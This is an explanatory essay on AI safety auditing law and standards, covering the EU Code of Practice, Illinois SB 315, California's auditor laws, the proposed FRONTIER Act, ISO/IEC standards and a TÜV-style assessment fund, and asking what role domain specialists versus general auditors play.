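The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Besides testing their own models, signatories must normally appoint "adequately qualified" independent evaluators. These evaluators need significant expertise in the field of the risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and good information security. Under the Code, a company's own testing teams should also combine technical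 expertise with knowledge of the risk. Suitable backgrounds include a doctorate or three years of relevant work.

This rule gives domain specialists a clearer role than any other in the table. However, an outside evaluator must know both the field and how to test models, so a virologist can't qualify on her knowledge of viruses alone. An organisation like SecureBio, which employs specialists in both, has the strongest claim to qualify.

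A signatory does not need an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it tried early on to find a qualified evaluator and failed. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception is practical because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it means that strict qualification requirements can leave a model with no outside evaluator.

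The developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to give the EU's AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. An evaluator who considers a model too dangerous can therefore alert the regulator but can't stop the release.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York also regulate the largest developers, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

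The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this requirement as including experience of employing or contracting with others, so an auditor can bring in the expertise. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, which can't depend on the result (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

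The law therefore creates work for evaluation specialists and large audit firms. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that both small boutique firms and the big international accounting firms were capable of doing the audits, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. A virologist might help an auditor judge a company's biology tests, but the published summaries of the law don't mention virology or any other field in which AI could cause harm.

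Specialists inside the companies may gain more from the law's whistleblower protections. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an anonymous reporting process in which a large developer must send the employee monthly updates and its directors quarterly summaries. This might reassure staff who, like many at the FAA, doubt that anyone will address their concerns. The monthly updates make it harder for a company to leave a report unanswered, though they don't oblige it to fix anything.

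The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation of the law, My Rewind 93.5 reports. If an auditor considers a model dangerous but finds that the company followed every required procedure, the company may owe nothing.

### Audits against a company's own promises

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires a large developer in Illinois to write, publish and comply with its own frontier AI framework, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks. The auditor is therefore partly checking whether the company has followed its own framework, so the audit's value depends on what the company committed to do.

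In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Stelling and colleagues found that independent oversight was largely absent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal audit, and only Anthropic described a role like a chief risk officer in detail. Companies often described important steps, such as pausing development, in noncommittal phrases such as "may consider". If a framework doesn't promise that outsiders will vet the company's test protocols, a compliance auditor can't report the lack of outside vetting as a breach.

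Compliance audits could reward vague frameworks, because a company that promised very little could pass easily while one that made detailed commitments could fail by missing a single deadline. Illinois reduces this problem by listing subjects every framework must address, but companies still have some choice in how specific to be.

Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Domain specialists could help most here, because a fixed list of risks can't include a danger that nobody has noticed. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it has promised. The researchers also had to use judgement in scoring, and they based their criteria on an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of them. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the missing commitments, which anyone can confirm by reading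 the frameworks.

### California's registry and its accountants

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state to set up a public registry of auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. An organisation that only tests models for dangerous abilities would apparently not need to register.

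A registered auditor must ensure that its team collectively has the necessary skills, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. Auditing a company that uses AI to recommend medicines, for example, could require someone who understands prescribing. The auditor also can't review its own work. This rule would have barred a Norwegian shipping consultant from certifying a safety system he had helped to write.

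The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and competence requirements if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards also require competence, so the exemption doesn't let accountants assess matters they aren't competent to judge. But the accountancy profession decides what its competence rule means, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints. The law has no comparable provision for physicians or security engineers.

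The law is stricter than AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, about people who hope to work for the company under audit. An individual can't discuss a job with that company while taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the law also banned auditors from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but lawmakers removed that ban.

SB 813, the second law, concerns independent verification organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state must decide by January 2028 how such organisations will qualify. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state can also consult universities, consumer groups, unions and others, but it doesn't have to include anyone from medicine, biology or network security. Since the groups advise on both standards and qualifications,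 their members could influence which organisations qualify.

The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers don't have to hire one of the new organisations, and an audit is only one piece of evidence if someone later sues over harm from an AI system. Earlier drafts gave certification more force. One would have created a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to disprove it. Under the final law, a physician's testimony that a medical chatbot was unsafe doesn't have to overcome such a presumption.

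Lawmakers also changed what an audit would examine. An older version of SB 813 defined a covered audit as a check on whether a model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version refers to internal controls, processes and systems. Another version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have set up a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The changes meant that auditors would not have to certify safety before the state had agreed how to measure it, but they also made it easier for someone who knows management systems but little about AI to meet the definition.

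### The accord and the FRONTIER Act

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in the White House accord of September 2026 to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. No statute defines who counts as its auditor, so a company could presumably choose an accounting firm, a consultancy or a research group. The independent committee due to review compliance by the end of January 2027 may influence that choice, but it can't fine anyone.

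The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as its first two sponsors, and showed the bill still in committee in September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two separate checks.

The first is an annual audit, much like Illinois's, of whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The second applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A licensed verifier would assess whether such a company's framework and safeguards were adequate, and report at least every six months. This would address the main weakness of a compliance audit, which a company can pass by following an inadequate framework.

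Domain specialists could take part in this process in two ways. The government would set up procedures for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licences. A verifier could also subcontract part of its work to an organisation with specialised expertise, and would have to tell the government about the technical qualifications of everyone involved. The verifier would still be responsible for the report, and its lead partner would sign it. If a subcontracted virologist thought the risk unacceptable and the partner disagreed, the partner would decide. The partner would have to certify that the report omitted nothing material, which might cover a serious disagreement, but the rules for these reports contain nothing about dissenting opinions.

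The bill's definition of catastrophic risk limits which specialists are relevant. It covers only single incidents, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of control, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gave slightly wrong doses to thousands of patients, one at a time, would fall outside the definition, so a verifier would have little reason to hire a physician to look for that harm.

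After a bad report, the company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it was responding, and the verifier would have another week to give an opinion on that response. The company would then have to include the opinion in a report to the government. The bill sets penalties for failing to provide these documents, but later regulations would set out when a company must make a correction. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

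The verifier's hardest task would be to apply the bill's definition of acceptable risk, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A virologist can help estimate the danger, and an economist some of the benefits, but neither is qualified to decide how many possible deaths a benefit is worth. The bill would license a private organisation to make this judgement, which is political as well as technical. The Secretary would keep the final decision only in emergencies.

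### Management systems and models

Auditing a management system and testing a model require different knowledge. If a company sells a chatbot that advises hospital staff on which patients to treat first, a management-system auditor asks whether the company has assessed the risks, named someone responsible and investigated complaints. A model tester gives the chatbot several hundred cases and compares its advice with that of experienced emergency physicians. The chatbot could miss sepsis even though the company's records are excellent, or it could work well while the company has no plan for noticing when an update makes it worse.

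ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, monitor its work and correct problems. The organisation chooses suitable controls and must justify any it leaves out. The standard doesn't set a score that a model must reach, and the organisation decides what its staff need to know. It can therefore apply to very different organisations, as the ISM code does in shipping.

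ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older, general standard for certifying management systems. Auditors have to understand AI and its risks, auditing methods, and the client's line of business. An AI developer's business is presumably software, so an audit team could meet that last requirement without knowing any virology.

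The older standard allows audit teams to bring in technical experts, but the experts work under an auditor's direction and don't act as auditors. A physician on such a team could explain why a complaint about the hospital chatbot was serious, and the auditor would decide whether it showed a failure of the management system. The standard also forbids certification bodies from selling advice on management systems, which addresses the conflict of interest found in Norwegian shipping.

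Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had gained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which covers how the company manages AI. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against misuse for weapons because of what that model might be able to do. A well-run management system should make it more likely that someone orders the right test, but specialists still have to design the test and interpret the result.

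### Who writes Europe's standards

For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, the EU relies heavily on technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Whoever writes the standard therefore influences what a qualified assessor looks for.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC gave this work to a joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts and vote on the drafts. Organisations representing consumers and trade unions can take part and comment, but not vote. Participants also have to attend meetings for years, usually at an employer's expense, which is easier for a large technology company than for a patients' group or a hospital that needs its physicians on the wards.

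Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying and opposes corporate influence on EU policy, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies, while fewer than one in ten represented civil society. The count does not show how members argued or voted. A person's employer is also a poor guide to their knowledge of a field. An engineer at a medical device company counts as industry but may know a great deal about how hospital equipment fails, while someone from a digital rights group may know little about medicine.

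The count is therefore better evidence of an imbalance of interests than of a shortage of domain specialists. But such a shortage would probably matter, because the committee's main standards have to suit many kinds of AI. They describe risk management or data quality in general terms, as the official description of safety management on Norwegian railways did, and someone who knows the field has to work out what those terms mean for a particular product. If a company decides this alone, an assessor who doesn't know the field will struggle to tell whether the company's interpretation is reasonable.

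### Large firms and small specialists

The case for general auditors rests partly on their capacity. A large accounting firm has thousands of staff, offices in many countries, and long experience of keeping records and managing conflicts of interest. It could examine every developer in the same way each year. By contrast, only a few dozen organisations worldwide assess AI systems, and fewer still know much about virology. The FRONTIER Act allows for this scarcity by delaying its requirement to hire a verifier until a year after the government has licensed one able to take on a client. Congress's auditors would also report annually on whether there were enough verifiers.

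General auditors are also well suited to answering some of the questions. To find out whether a company ran the biology test it had promised before a release, an auditor has to obtain the records, check the dates and refuse excuses. This doesn't require a virologist, who might do it less well if the science distracted her. But a general auditor who finds the test in the records can't tell whether it would have detected a dangerous model.

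Critics doubt that either group has reliable methods yet. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, so it has a reason to want a delay. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, arguing that third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks depended on methods that didn't yet exist.

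At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld, head of the Transparency Coalition, compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which he said businesses wouldn't work without. The comparison is strongest for compliance. An accountant can check a company's figures against invoices, bank records and detailed accounting rules, and an AI auditor can do something similar with test logs and a published framework. But an auditor has no comparable records for checking an estimate of the chance that a model will help someone cause an epidemic.

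Assessments would make good use of both groups if general auditors checked whether a company did what it promised and specialists judged whether the promises and tests were good enough. The FRONTIER Act's two checks come close to this division, but one organisation would still sign each report. A simple improvement would be to let subcontracted specialists sign the part they wrote, so that a lead partner could disagree with their conclusion but couldn't quietly rewrite it.

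### An inspection body modelled on TÜV

Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect products from cars to medical devices, could be another model for organising assessment. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies create something similar before a disaster happens.

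Companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that a leading company would pay $10 million to $50 million. Even the lower figure would match the annual budget of the US government's centre for testing AI. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would also rotate them between companies and give them a protected way to report interference. In the longer term, recognised bodies would accredit assessors against agreed standards.

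The proposal would largely solve the problem of companies choosing their own assessors. An evaluator could publish a harsh report on a developer without worrying that the developer would refuse to hire it again. It might still worry about the fund, since the companies would provide most of the fund's money and have a say in the rules. The balance between industry and other members on the fund's board would therefore matter a great deal.

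The eligibility rules could also exclude useful people. Koivula and Tlaie suggest requiring a record of successful red teaming and strong security. A university virology department would probably lack the red-teaming record, so its staff would have to work through an established evaluator. Rotation would also be difficult because it requires several groups that can do the same job. If only two organisations could assess biological risk, they would exchange the same clients every few years.

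Boilers are also easier to inspect than AI models. Early inspectors saw many similar boilers, learned why some burst, and could look for the same cracks and faulty valves elsewhere. Kahneman and Klein would expect reliable expertise to develop under these conditions. AI assessors have no record of catastrophes to learn from, and the models change every few months. Koivula and Tlaie themselves accept that insurance, which helped pay for boiler inspections, would be harder to arrange for AI because the possible damage is global.

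TÜV's history also includes failures. TÜV Rheinland assessed the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that made breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling many of them with industrial silicone and hiding this from the assessors. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a body in TÜV Rheinland's position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the company's business records, though it had to act if it saw signs of a problem. An inspection body for AI could avoid that gap if its rules required it to test the models as well as check the paperwork, sometimes without notice, and to employ people with the expertise to recognise a problem in a model.
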